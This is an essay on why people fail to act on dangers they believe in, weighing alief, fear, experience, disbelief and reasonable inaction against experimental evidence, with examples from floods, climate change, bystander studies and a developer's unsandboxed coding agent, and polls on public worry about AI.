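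The releases may have made investors less afraid of an extreme outcome, or less hopeful about growth. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with rising hopes. The investors who set the price of safe bonds may expect other people to get the gains from AI. People who grow rich from AI may save much of the money, or faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts. Averages may also hide differences between releases. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

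A bond price combines the expectations of many investors, giving more weight to the rich ones, so it can't show whether the nurse believes her 10%, but her own finances might. Chow and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects transformative AI soon, and for whom this is "not merely a belief in a belief", should consider betting that interest rates will rise. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about making such a bet.

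### Telling a thin belief from a missing alief

If the householder really believes there is a flood risk and lacks only the automatic alarm, her choices should reflect that belief when she has time to think. A bet can test this. A ticket that pays $100 if her house floods this year is worth $1 to someone who puts the chance at 1%. If she will pay about $1 for it but won't buy insurance at an equally fair price, something other than disbelief is stopping her. If she offers ten cents, she is behaving as if the chance were one in a thousand. She might just dislike gambling, so researchers should also ask what she would pay for tickets on events she readily believes in, such as rain.

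Another test is to see what the householder infers from the risk. Price says elsewhere in the Gifford Lectures that people who believe something normally believe some of its consequences too, although they may miss them when tired or frightened. One could ask the householder where she would store her photograph albums, or whether a buyer should pay less for her house because of the river. If she lacks only an alief, she should answer sensibly and calmly. Someone with a thin belief may repeat "1% a year" and be astonished to hear that it comes to 26% over thirty years. The nurse might have no idea how much of her 10% risk falls in the next five years, or what news would change it. She could still believe the figure, as Levy's students believe in evolution, but she would need to have it explained more than she would need to be frightened.

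Raising the stakes should expose a half-belief. Researchers could quote the householder a higher premium and then ask her again how likely a flood is. If she still says 26% and adds that the policy costs too much, she has weighed the danger and decided to accept it. If she now feels sure that there won't be a flood, she has dropped her belief, as the man late for his train did. A higher premium is no evidence about the river unless she thinks the insurer has learned something. Researchers could raise the stakes for the developer by putting the only copy of his wedding photographs on the machine where he runs his coding agent. If he believes in the danger and lacks only the alarm, he should make a backup as soon as he gets a moment to think about it.

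## Fifth view: doing nothing can be a reasonable response

A developer who believes in the danger, and feels uneasy about it, may still have a good reason to leave his settings alone. Precautions take money, time or attention, and a person who took them all would get little else done. Suppose again that one session in a thousand ends in a ruinous deletion, and that repairing the damage takes 16 hours. On average he loses 16 hours ÷ 1,000, or about 58 seconds, per session. If the agent asks twenty questions in a session and he takes five seconds to read each one, he spends 100 seconds on them. Even if the questions prevented every deletion, he would save time by switching them off. By contrast, a backup that takes half an hour to set up and lets him restore his files in minutes would save him more than 15 hours on average over the next thousand sessions.

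Whether the householder should buy insurance is less clear. If a flood would do $60,000 of damage, a 1% yearly chance means an average loss of $600 a year. An insurer has to cover its staff as well as its claims, so it might charge $800. Someone with $60,000 to spare could sensibly go uninsured and save an average of $200 a year. Someone whose house is nearly all she owns should probably buy the insurance, because a flood would ruin her. These two people could make opposite decisions even if they agreed on the chance of a flood and dreaded it equally.

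### Precautions that protect other people

Doing nothing is easier to defend when most of the benefit of a precaution goes to others. Suppose someone can spend £100 on cutting her greenhouse gas emissions, and that this lowers the total expected damage from climate change by £1,000, spread evenly over a million people. Her own share of the benefit is:

£1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = £0.001

That is a tenth of a penny, so she ends up £99.999 worse off. If all million people spend £100, each gets a million tenths of a penny, or £1,000, and is £900 better off. But whatever the others do, each person is better off keeping their own £100. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it can arise even if everybody understands and fears the danger. AI developers who expect their rivals to press ahead regardless can make much the same argument.

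The arithmetic assumes that she cares only about herself. Her £100 saves other people almost £1,000, so it is worth spending if she values a stranger's pound at least a tenth as much as her own. Many people probably do, but they may not want to be the only ones paying.

Most people in laboratory versions of this problem are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they believe that others contribute. Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025), in *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, review this research and offer a simple model of it. In one version, a person chooses how much to give so as to maximise:

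ln(w − g) + rG − θ(b − g)

Here w is the money she starts with, g is what she gives, G is what everybody gives in total, and r is the benefit she gets from each pound of that total. The last term is guilt. She thinks that others expect her to give b, and θ measures how bad she feels about each pound by which she falls short. (If she gives b or more, the term is zero.)

Say she has £10, r is 0.05 and θ is 0.2. Without the guilt she would give nothing, because giving even the first pound would leave her less satisfied. With the guilt, she gives whatever she thinks others expect, up to £6. A group of such people could settle at giving £5 each or at giving nothing, depending on what each thinks the others expect.

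People often expect too little of others. Fallucchi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sparkman and others in which Americans thought that 37–43% of the country supported major climate policies, when the true figures were between about two thirds and four fifths. French farmers likewise underestimated how many of their peers were willing to join environmental schemes. People can't easily see who has insulated a loft or changed their diet, and 57% of Americans rarely or never talk about global warming, so others can easily mistake their silence for indifference.

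In a global survey by Andre and colleagues, people who thought others were more willing to contribute to fighting climate change were also more willing themselves. When the researchers showed participants the true figures, donations and support for climate policy both rose, particularly among sceptics. This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because willing people assume others are like them. So at least some people who do nothing are acting sensibly on a false belief about how willing others are, and frightening them with pictures of floods would not correct that belief.

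### Whether the precaution seems worth taking

Even a precaution that protects only the person who takes it can seem useless or too difficult. Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975 and later extended, divides a person's thinking about a danger into two parts. Threat appraisal is her risk perception, which covers how severe the harm would be and how vulnerable she is to it. Coping appraisal covers efficacy (whether the precaution works and whether she can take it) and how much money, time or trouble it requires. If the threat seems serious but the precaution seems hopeless, she will probably be frightened and do nothing about the danger. She may try to reduce her fear instead, for example by avoiding the news.

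Two neighbours who give the same odds of a flood and worry about it equally should therefore behave differently if only one trusts the insurer to pay. Some evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. Andow and Hope, in *Climate Change and Psychology*, cite a 2021 review of meta-analyses on how people adapt to climate change, in which both kinds of efficacy belief were among the strongest predictors of what people did.

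But confidence in a precaution may predict action without causing it. A woman who has fitted a flood barrier knows she can fit one, and she has a motive to think it works. Threat appraisal may also look less important than it is. If nearly everyone in a survey of a flood plain thinks floods are dangerous, that belief can't explain why some prepare and others don't, even if nobody would prepare without it. Experiments that raise people's confidence in a precaution are a better test.

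*Moral Disengagement and the Motivational Gap in Climate Change* (Peeters, Diependaele and Sterckx, 2019) mentions a survey in which 47% of respondents gave a lack of control as a reason for not doing something about climate change. Andow and Hope warn that the bigger a problem seems, the more likely people are to think it is beyond them. A warning could therefore make people think the threat is greater and feel less able to cope with it. The nurse who hears of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe may believe it and dread it, but still see nothing useful she could do.

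### Other people's calm

Someone who isn't sure how serious a danger is can reasonably look at what other people are doing. If a hundred neighbours have lived by the river for decades and none has flood insurance, perhaps they know something about the river that the makers of the flood maps don't.

The best-known experiment on this dates from 1968, when the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. When all three people were real participants, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each participant had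 been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25^3).

The students may have reasoned quite well. Suppose one of them initially thinks a fire is as likely as not, and that each of the other two has a 25% chance of staying seated if there is a fire and a 90% chance if there isn't. When both stay seated, the odds of a fire fall from 1 to (0.25 ÷ 0.9)², or about 0.08, a probability of about 7%. But this calculation works only if the others decided independently. If they are staying seated because she is, their calm is no evidence about the smoke, and all three may stay in the room because each is reassured by the other two.

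Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Grace (2021) quotes Latané and Darley's list of what the students thought it was, which includes steam, vapour from the air conditioning and, in two cases, a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. If we take the students at their word, the other people in the room had changed what they believed, so they didn't fail to act on a danger they understood.

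In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) describe another experiment, in which participants couldn't see one another and so couldn't be reassured by calm faces. Each participant overheard somebody having an epileptic seizure, and thought either that nobody else could hear it or that one or four other people could. Participants were still slower to report the seizure when they thought others were listening. Darley and Latané call this diffusion of responsibility, because each person feels less obliged to act when somebody else might. This is partly reasonable, since one call for help is usually enough, but it can end with nobody calling.

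Laboratory emergencies may exaggerate how often bystanders fail to help. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries that found bystanders usually intervene in real public conflicts, and that somebody is more likely to help when more people are present. This doesn't quite contradict Darley and Latané, because if each of ten bystanders independently had only a 30% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would still be 97%.

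### Fire alarms

Yudkowsky thinks the students in the smoke mistook their fear of looking foolish for uncertainty about whether there was a fire. He points out that people readily leave when a fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. In his view, an alarm works by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too.

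He uses this to argue against people who want to put off work on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, until it is clearly close. He says the alarm they are waiting for won't come. Even experts often can't tell when a technology is near. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Any sign of AGI will also be open to argument, because whenever a computer does something impressive, people can conclude that the task was easier than it looked. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the debate, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI managed all of them, but people still didn't generally agree that AGI was close.

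So a person can have a sensible reason for waiting each day and still end up waiting too long. Yudkowsky suggests a test for anyone who claims it is too early to act. If they have really thought about it, they should have a schedule of what they will do and when. Likewise, a householder who says she will buy insurance "when the risk gets serious" should be able to say what level of risk she means.

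Grace agrees that people hide their fear, but doubts that they need an alarm to stop hiding it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them what to do, then left promptly. Grace thinks alarms work in several ways, such as by waking people, making an unbearable noise, or giving an order from an authority they would rather not defy. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that alarms also work because schools drill children to leave when the bell rings. If so, an alarm triggers a trained response, which is close to what Gendler means by an alief.

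Grace thinks groups usually become concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Scientists' worries about recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way until they led to a conference at Asilomar. Several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 report, which followed earlier concern among smaller groups. She also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were the ones making a mistake, since there was no fire and people on their own may be too easily alarmed.

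A reader commenting on the forum copy of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that the rarity of alarms is the problem, because it leaves most dangers with nothing to create common knowledge of them. Grace's examples can't settle this, because they are dangers that people did act on and so don't show how often gradual concern comes too late.

Her most useful observation may be that embarrassment is about standing out for any reason, not only about fear. She finds it hard to wear a heavy-duty mask when nobody else does, but she would also find it hard to wear a cape. If that is right, we would expect people to neglect visible precautions more than private ones. A developer whose whole team lets its agents run unchecked may not want to be the one who slows things down, but he can make a backup without anybody noticing.

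### Reasons and excuses

A good reason for doing nothing can also serve as an excuse. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid feeling guilty when they break their own moral standards. Peeters and colleagues apply it to people in rich countries who think climate change is a serious wrong but needlessly keep adding to it. Such people may question the evidence, compare themselves with somebody worse, say that the government should deal with it, or say that everyone is responsible, which leaves nobody in particular to act.

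Peeters and colleagues accept that such arguments usually contain some truth, but object to how people use them. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that a Sunday drive in a fuel-hungry car doesn't cause climate change, because the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change and isn't unusual. Peeters and colleagues reply that the question is how much the climate will change, and that every drive adds a tiny but "fully real" amount to that change. What is usual also varies from place to place. The average American ate 115 kg of meat in 2013, when the world average was 43 kg.

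The £100 example supports them on the first point. The spender gets back a tenth of a penny but does £1,000 worth of good. Someone who says her £100 "makes no difference" has confused the two, and the mistake suits her. But their reply doesn't refute a conditional cooperator, who can admit her contribution would do some good and still think it unfair to pay while others don't.

Experiments suggest people bend their beliefs to suit themselves. Fallucchi and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Di Tella and others, in which participants played down other people's generosity to justify being less generous themselves, even when they could earn money by judging it accurately. In another experiment, people avoided finding out what others expected of them when the answer might have made it harder to keep money for themselves. So when someone says she would act if others did, she may have a low opinion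 of the others because she does not want to act.

"It's human nature" can become an excuse too. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that Americans worried less about climate change than about terrorism because the human brain didn't evolve to respond to threats like global warming. Atkinson and Jacquet (2021) list 25 psychological barriers that researchers have proposed since about the late 1990s. They reject the common conclusion that humans are "not designed" to solve the problem, partly because people differ far too much for that to be true. In a survey published in 2019, the share who called climate change a major threat was 38% in Israel, 59% in the United States and 90% in Greece, though people's brains presumably evolved in much the same way in all three countries.

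Atkinson and Jacquet also object that the same trait can help or hinder action. The wish to fit in discourages people from acting when their neighbours don't, and encourages them when their neighbours do. They attribute inaction mainly to values, norms, institutions and technologies, all of which can change, and they worry that blaming the brain gives people a reason not to try. Their survey figures measure concern, so they don't show whether concerned Greeks do any more than unconcerned Israelis. The figures are also compatible with a widespread tendency to feel too little about remote dangers, because politics and education could still make concern vary between countries. But they are evidence against the view that inaction is the fixed response of the human mind.

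### Cheap precautions for oneself

Most of these arguments fit shared problems much better than they fit the householder's decision. Nearly all the benefit of her flood insurance would go to her, however few of her neighbours bought it. Nobody would see her fill in the form, so she needn't fear looking foolish. She also has little to feel guilty about, because the risk is mainly to her own property. If she believes the danger is real, trusts the insurer and can afford the premium, the main reason left for not buying is that the policy is poor value. That may be true at $800 a year, but it is much less plausible for a cheap radon test, or for a backup that takes half an hour and saves more than 15 hours.

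Some small precautions against climate change raise the same difficulty. Peeters and colleagues mention taking showers instead of baths, maintaining a car properly and drying clothes on a line, which they consider cheap and easy. Drying clothes on a line saves electricity whether or not anyone else does the same, so a collective-action problem can't explain why someone uses a dryer. She may think the convenience is worth the money, or she may use it out of habit. Andow and Hope note that habits are hard to break partly because people can carry them out without thinking, and if she has never thought about using the dryer, she hasn't made a considered choice to use it.

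Researchers can always suppose that acting has a hidden drawback. Perhaps the householder hates paperwork, or can't bear to think about floods for as long as it takes to buy a policy. But they would have to measure such drawbacks separately from behaviour, just as they would have to measure dread. They could ask her for the highest premium she would consider worth paying, and have an insurer offer her a policy for less. If she says $700 and ignores an offer of $500, price isn't what stops her. If the paperwork is the obstacle, she should sign once somebody has filled in the form for her.

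They could also ask whether she thinks she ought to be insured. A woman who has weighed the risk and accepted it should be ready to defend her decision, perhaps by pointing to her savings. If she instead says she really must get round to it, and says the same a year later, her inaction isn't reasonable by her own standards.

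## Which explanations the experiments favour

Suppose researchers could change one thing about the householder and leave the rest of her alone. They could convince her that the danger is greater, frighten her, persuade her that insurers really pay, or fill in the form for her. The five views disagree about which of these would get her to insure:

| View | Stronger belief | Stronger feeling | More efficacy | Easier to act |
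|---|---|---|---|---|
| The automatic response is missing | Little effect | Brief effect | Little effect | Large effect, if something prompts her |
| The feeling is missing | Little effect, unless it frightens her | Large effect | Little effect while she is calm | Little effect while she is calm |
| The experience is missing | Little effect, if she only reads about floods | Some effect, if it is like having been flooded | Little effect | Little effect |
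| She doesn't really believe it | Large effect, if her belief really changes | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Doing nothing is reasonable | Large effect, if insurance becomes worth its price | Little effect | Large effect | Large effect |

Few supporters of any view would defend everything in its row. Loewenstein and his colleagues, for instance, never denied that prices matter. But the rows differ enough for experiments to favour some views over others.

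Psychologists have run hundreds of relevant experiments, though few are about floods or software. Conner and Norman (2025) complain in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* that the field relies too heavily on studies of health. Many of the experiments also measured only what people said they would do.

### How big an effect is

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. To average results about cigarettes with results about cancer tests, researchers express each one in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. If the standard deviation of people's weekly exercise is 50 minutes, a leaflet that adds 10 minutes has an effect of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

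For a yes-or-no action, it helps to imagine 100 households of which 20 would insure anyway. An effect of 0.2 would raise that to about 26, and an effect of 0.5 to about 37. (This assumes that readiness to insure follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point on it buys.)

### Telling people about the danger

In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014) collected experiments that had made people take a risk more seriously than a control group did. On average, intentions to take precautions rose by 0.31 standard deviations across 217 tests, and behaviour changed by 0.23 across 93 tests. If 20 in 100 households would otherwise buy insurance, a change of 0.23 would raise that to 27.

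So changing how people judge a danger changes what they do, but only slightly. Belief may not explain the whole effect, because "taking a risk more seriously" covered four things: thinking the harm more likely, thinking it more severe, feeling afraid now, and expecting to feel something such as regret later. Making people think a harm more likely had a larger effect when they also became more afraid or came to see the harm as more severe.

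Efficacy made an even clearer difference. The effects were largest when experiments raised people's sense of the risk, their trust in the precaution and their confidence that they could take it, all together. Intentions then rose by 0.98 and behaviour changed by 0.45. On the imaginary street, about 35 of the 100 households would be insured.

These figures describe what happens after people change their minds about a risk, but many warnings fail to change them. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal and the subsequent vaccination intentions and uptake?* (Parsons and colleagues, 2018) included vaccination messages whether or not they had made people take the risk more seriously. Across 29 interventions, the average effect on how seriously people took the risk was only 0.16. The effect on intentions was 0.14, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In vaccination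 experiments that did make people take the risk more seriously, intentions rose by 0.38 and behaviour changed by 0.33. Some people who seem to ignore a danger may therefore not have been convinced of it by the warning.

A genetic test gives a person information about her own risk, so its result should be harder to dismiss than a general warning. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (2016), Hollands, French and colleagues reviewed 18 trials in which some people received a DNA-based estimate of their risk of a disease. They found no significant effect on smoking, diet, exercise or any other behaviour measured, or on motivation to change. In the six smoking trials, which included 2,663 people, the odds of quitting were 0.92 times as high among those given the genetic estimate. If 20% of the others quit, about 19% of those given the estimate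 would quit, with an uncertainty range of about 14% to 25%.

The trials might have missed an effect for several reasons. Hollands and colleagues rated most of the evidence as low in quality. In some trials the comparison group also got a personal warning, based on family history for example, so those trials tested only what the DNA result added. And some people who got genetic results learned that they did not carry the risky variant. That last problem matters less than it seems, because people with bad news did not clearly change their behaviour more than people with good news. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a review with two further trials, also found no evidence of better diet or exercise.

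Three of the views can explain this result. The trials found no increase in depression or anxiety, so perhaps the news didn't frighten anyone. However, a general anxiety scale could easily miss a specific worry about lung cancer. The participants had also only read about their risk, not experienced it. Or they may have reasoned that smoking is dangerous with or without the gene, and that quitting was no easier than before.

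Arguments can change what people say about AI, too. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued the book's case, and Kestin raised objections. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

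The change in the median looks dramatic because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. There was no control group, and some people may have wanted to be polite to a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares also didn't measure what anyone did afterwards. The closest they came was asking whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, and 93% had already agreed before the talk.

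### Frightening people

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined experiments on 27,372 people in 248 groups. Fear appeals had an average effect size of 0.29 compared with milder messages or none. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired, although many health campaigners had warned that they could.

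The 0.29 figure combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages changed behaviour when they stressed both how bad the harm would be and the reader's own risk (the plausible range was 0.24 to 0.63), but had no clear effect on it when they stressed only how bad the harm would be (−0.08 to 0.42). The householder might therefore ignore a film about floods in general but respond to one that mentions her street.

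If people mainly lack fear, making them much more afraid should make them much more likely to act. In the 71 groups where researchers asked about fear, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation, which is a large effect. The outcomes in those same groups changed by only 0.30. Extra fear didn't help, either. In 21 groups where researchers could compare a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one, the difference was −0.05, or practically nothing. (That estimate is rough, and could hide a modest effect in either direction.)

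It isn't even certain that fear caused the effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that a gruesome message may also disgust people or make them angry. It usually contains information about the danger too, so a fear appeal changes belief and feeling together.

Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they also told people that the precaution worked or that they could manage it, and 0.21 when they didn't. This is the difference between about 34 and 26 insured households. But the two kinds of message were mostly tested in different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

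Experiments that varied efficacy directly are better evidence, but they don't all agree. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, with about 240 people in each comparison, a frightening message changed behaviour by 0.36 when efficacy was low, 0.52 when it was medium and 1.71 when it was high. In a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the frightening message worked best with no reassurance (1.42). It did nothing useful (−0.11) when combined with the claim that people have a built-in urge to exercise and would find it easy. That could be chance, since each comparison had only 40 people, or perhaps the participants didn't believe the claim.

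Fear appeals also worked about twice as well for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination, as for repeated ones (0.43 against 0.21). Fright might get the developer to make a backup this evening but do much less to make him read the fortieth permission question next month. This difference fits the idea that repeated actions depend on automatic responses, which a single fright can't change. It fits the idea of reasonable inaction equally well, because a repeated precaution takes more effort in total.

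### Making a danger feel close

Researchers can help people imagine dangers they can't expose them to, such as a flooded house. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that asks a person about her life and writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk has come true for her. She continues the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring phrases the system suggests.

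They tested it in two experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, the story was about needing a specialist doctor and waiting 14 months because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The personal stories made the risk feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. They also made it feel closer than the irrelevant writing did, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations.

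The effects on what people wanted done were much less consistent. Support for science funding was only 0.16 higher than with the expert's story, while support for protecting satellites was 0.54 higher. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that most people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite protection. Making a danger feel close may therefore have little effect on people who already have a settled view of it, as the householder does of her river.

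Neither experiment measured behaviour. The closest measure was whether people said they would oppose politicians who wanted to cut satellite security, and they answered minutes after writing the story. Their intention to oppose them was 0.41 stronger than that of people who read the expert's story.

The writing also taught participants facts, as well as giving them a substitute for experience. Many said they had discovered how much they relied on satellites, for paying by card among other things, and this knowledge may have changed their views. Others complained that they got so caught up in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

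### From intention to action

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. Intentions rose by 0.66 and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. The gap between intention and behaviour looks wider for exercise. Conner and Norman report a meta-analysis of 11 exercise experiments in which intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour changed by only 0.15.

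Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had barely changed intentions (0.07), and behaviour still changed by 0.20. Those programmes must have affected behaviour in some other way, perhaps by raising people's confidence. If the programmes that did strengthen intentions also had this other effect, the stronger intentions would account for only about 0.16 of the 0.36 change in behaviour. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

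Surveys that only compare people's intentions with their later behaviour give similar results. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. This means intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, and part of that 18% arises because people tend to intend what they already do.

The gap between intention and action is narrower when people have more control over the behaviour, and wider when they do it often and in the same setting, which lets habit take over. Habit could therefore explain why a developer who resolves to read every permission question fails to do so, but it is a poor explanation for why a householder who says she intends to buy a policy never does. She may have forgotten, found the form too long, or never meant it, since ticking "I intend to" on a questionnaire takes as little effort as ticking "I believe".

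### If-then plans

One way to narrow the gap is to decide in advance exactly when to act. The householder might tell herself, "If I've just poured my coffee on Saturday morning, then I'll ring the insurer." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that it ties an action to a cue, which can then trigger the action. They cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with over 8,000 people, in which such plans had an effect size of 0.65 on reaching goals.

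Researchers have since combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The outcomes included thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. Plans worked better when people phrased them in "if-then" form, rehearsed them, and strongly wanted to reach the goal.

These results are the best support for the view that people lack an automatic response. An if-then plan creates something like one part of an alief, a readiness to act when a certain cue appears. It doesn't tell the householder anything new about floods, and it needn't frighten her. If the plan gets her to ring the insurer, she didn't need more belief or dread to act.

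But she may only have forgotten. Researchers could check by sending some people a text message on Saturday morning instead of having them make a plan. If the message worked just as well, forgetting would be enough to explain why they hadn't acted. Plans also work better for people who strongly want the goal, which limits what the lack of a plan can explain. A plan will do little for someone who has never decided that she wants insurance.

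### Defaults

A default takes effect when a person does nothing, so it doesn't even require a plan. An insurer could include flood cover in every home policy unless the owner opted out. A coding agent could run in a sandbox unless the developer turned it off.

A successful default would protect many people but wouldn't reveal why they hadn't protected themselves, because it would cover householders regardless of whether they were frightened or believed the flood map. Knowing who opts out would be more useful. If people willing to bet on a flood keep the cover and those unwilling to bet opt out, then belief matters once acting on it takes no effort. If both groups keep it equally often, they may not be reading the policy.

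Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Conner and Norman mention a 2022 analysis by Maier and others suggesting that nudges don't change behaviour on average. That average covers many different techniques, so one of them could still work. A default also has to be tolerable, and a sandbox that the developer never noticed would be more likely to stay on than the permission questions were.

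### Which predictions held

Overall, the experiments best fit the idea that inaction is reasonable. It predicted that efficacy would matter a great deal, and behaviour changed most when people believed that the precaution would work and that they could take it. Sheeran, Harris and Epton also found that warnings did more when the precaution became less burdensome. But this view predicted that fear would do little, and fear appeals had some effect even when they didn't mention efficacy. Its supporters could reply that those messages also gave people information.

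The missing-feeling view is right that frightening people helps, but it overstates the importance of fear. A large increase in fear changed outcomes only slightly, and increasing fear further had no additional effect. If-then plans also work much better than they should if people need to feel dread before they act.

The success of if-then plans supports the explanation that people fail to act because they lack the relevant alief. So does the finding that fear has less effect on repeated actions than on one-off ones. But raising people's sense of a risk changed their behaviour somewhat without any training of their automatic responses. None of these meta-analyses measured automatic responses directly, so they can't show that the people who failed to act lacked the relevant response.

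Researchers have hardly tested disbelief and lack of experience fairly as explanations. They usually asked people how risky something was without penalising wrong answers, so some of the recorded changes in belief may not have been real. The As-If Machine experiments come closest to giving people the experience they lack, but they recorded only what people said.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the experiments weren't about people like the householder. An experiment that recruits everybody will also include people who are unaware of the danger, have already acted or have decided not to. An average effect of 0.23 could be a small effect on all of them or a large effect on a few. Tannenbaum and colleagues tried to compare people who had already started to act with people who hadn't. Most studies hadn't measured this, so they had to infer it from how each study described its participants.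 Fear appeals worked about equally well in both groups.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A better experiment would recruit people who already say they are in danger and measure their belief, alarm, efficacy and behaviour separately. Developers who give a coding agent full access to their machines and have no backup would be good subjects, because a backup is easy to make and researchers could check directly whether one exists.

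Researchers would first measure each developer's belief with a bet like the householder's, using a ticket that pays $100 if an agent wrongly deletes one of his files in the next three months. They would need to check the logs before paying out, because some people would otherwise delete a file themselves. To measure alarm, they could record how much the developer sweats and how uneasy he says he feels while the agent runs a risky-looking command. They would also ask whether he thinks a backup would save his files and whether he could set one up.

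They would then divide the developers at random into six groups:

- The first would get nothing.
- The second would read accurate odds of a deletion.
- The third would read the same odds with a frightening account by someone who lost a year's work.
- The fourth would read the odds and then watch an agent wipe a practice folder they had spent an hour filling.
- The fifth would read the odds and get a demonstration of how to make and restore a backup.
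- The sixth would read the odds and make an if-then plan.

The researchers would then repeat the measurements, because a frightening story might also change what people will bet. A month later they would check for backups.

Very low bets would again suggest disbelief. The most informative people would be those who pay a fair price for the ticket but still have no backup. If the frightening account leads them to make one, and does so only when it raises their alarm, they had not felt enough alarm to act. If the plan works while their alarm stays low, they needed a prompt to act, and a seventh group given a simple reminder would show whether they had just forgotten. If watching the deletion works better than the frightening account, though both produce the same bets and the same alarm, experience affects behaviour in some way besides changing belief or alarm. If the demonstration works best,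 they had doubted that a backup would work or that they could make one, rather than ignored the danger.

The experiment would need roughly 570 developers in each group, or 3,400 for six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 27% in the share of people with backups. A rise of that size is about equal to an effect of 0.23. Researchers would need still more developers to find out whether a treatment works differently for people who bet high and people who bet low.

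## Whether people who worry about AI avoid risky uses of it

Polls can't distinguish between the five views as well as that experiment would, but they cover far more people. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 52% of US adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% felt more excited. The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Use has grown much faster. In February, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. About a quarter of adults use one every day.

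### Whether the worried people are the users

If 52% of adults are worried about AI and 49% use chatbots, as few as 1% could be doing both, so these figures don't establish that people are ignoring their own worries. The minimum overlap is larger when the percentages are higher. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey in which 70% of Americans were concerned about increased AI use and 77% used AI, so at least 47% did both. In Britain, YouGov found in the same month that 75% of people were concerned that AI could threaten humanity and 37% never used it. If everyone else uses it at least sometimes, at least 38% of Britons have that concern and use AI. A separate YouGov article, *Britons are concerned about AI*, reports that half of Britons use it every week.

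It is better to directly compare how often more and less worried people use AI. Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) does this for the worry that people are becoming dependent on AI. Of the 38% who were very concerned about this, 68% used AI at least occasionally and 21% used it daily, compared with 69% and 21% of all adults. Worrying about dependence seems to have made no difference to how often people used AI, though the question was about "people", so respondents may have been worried about others rather than themselves.

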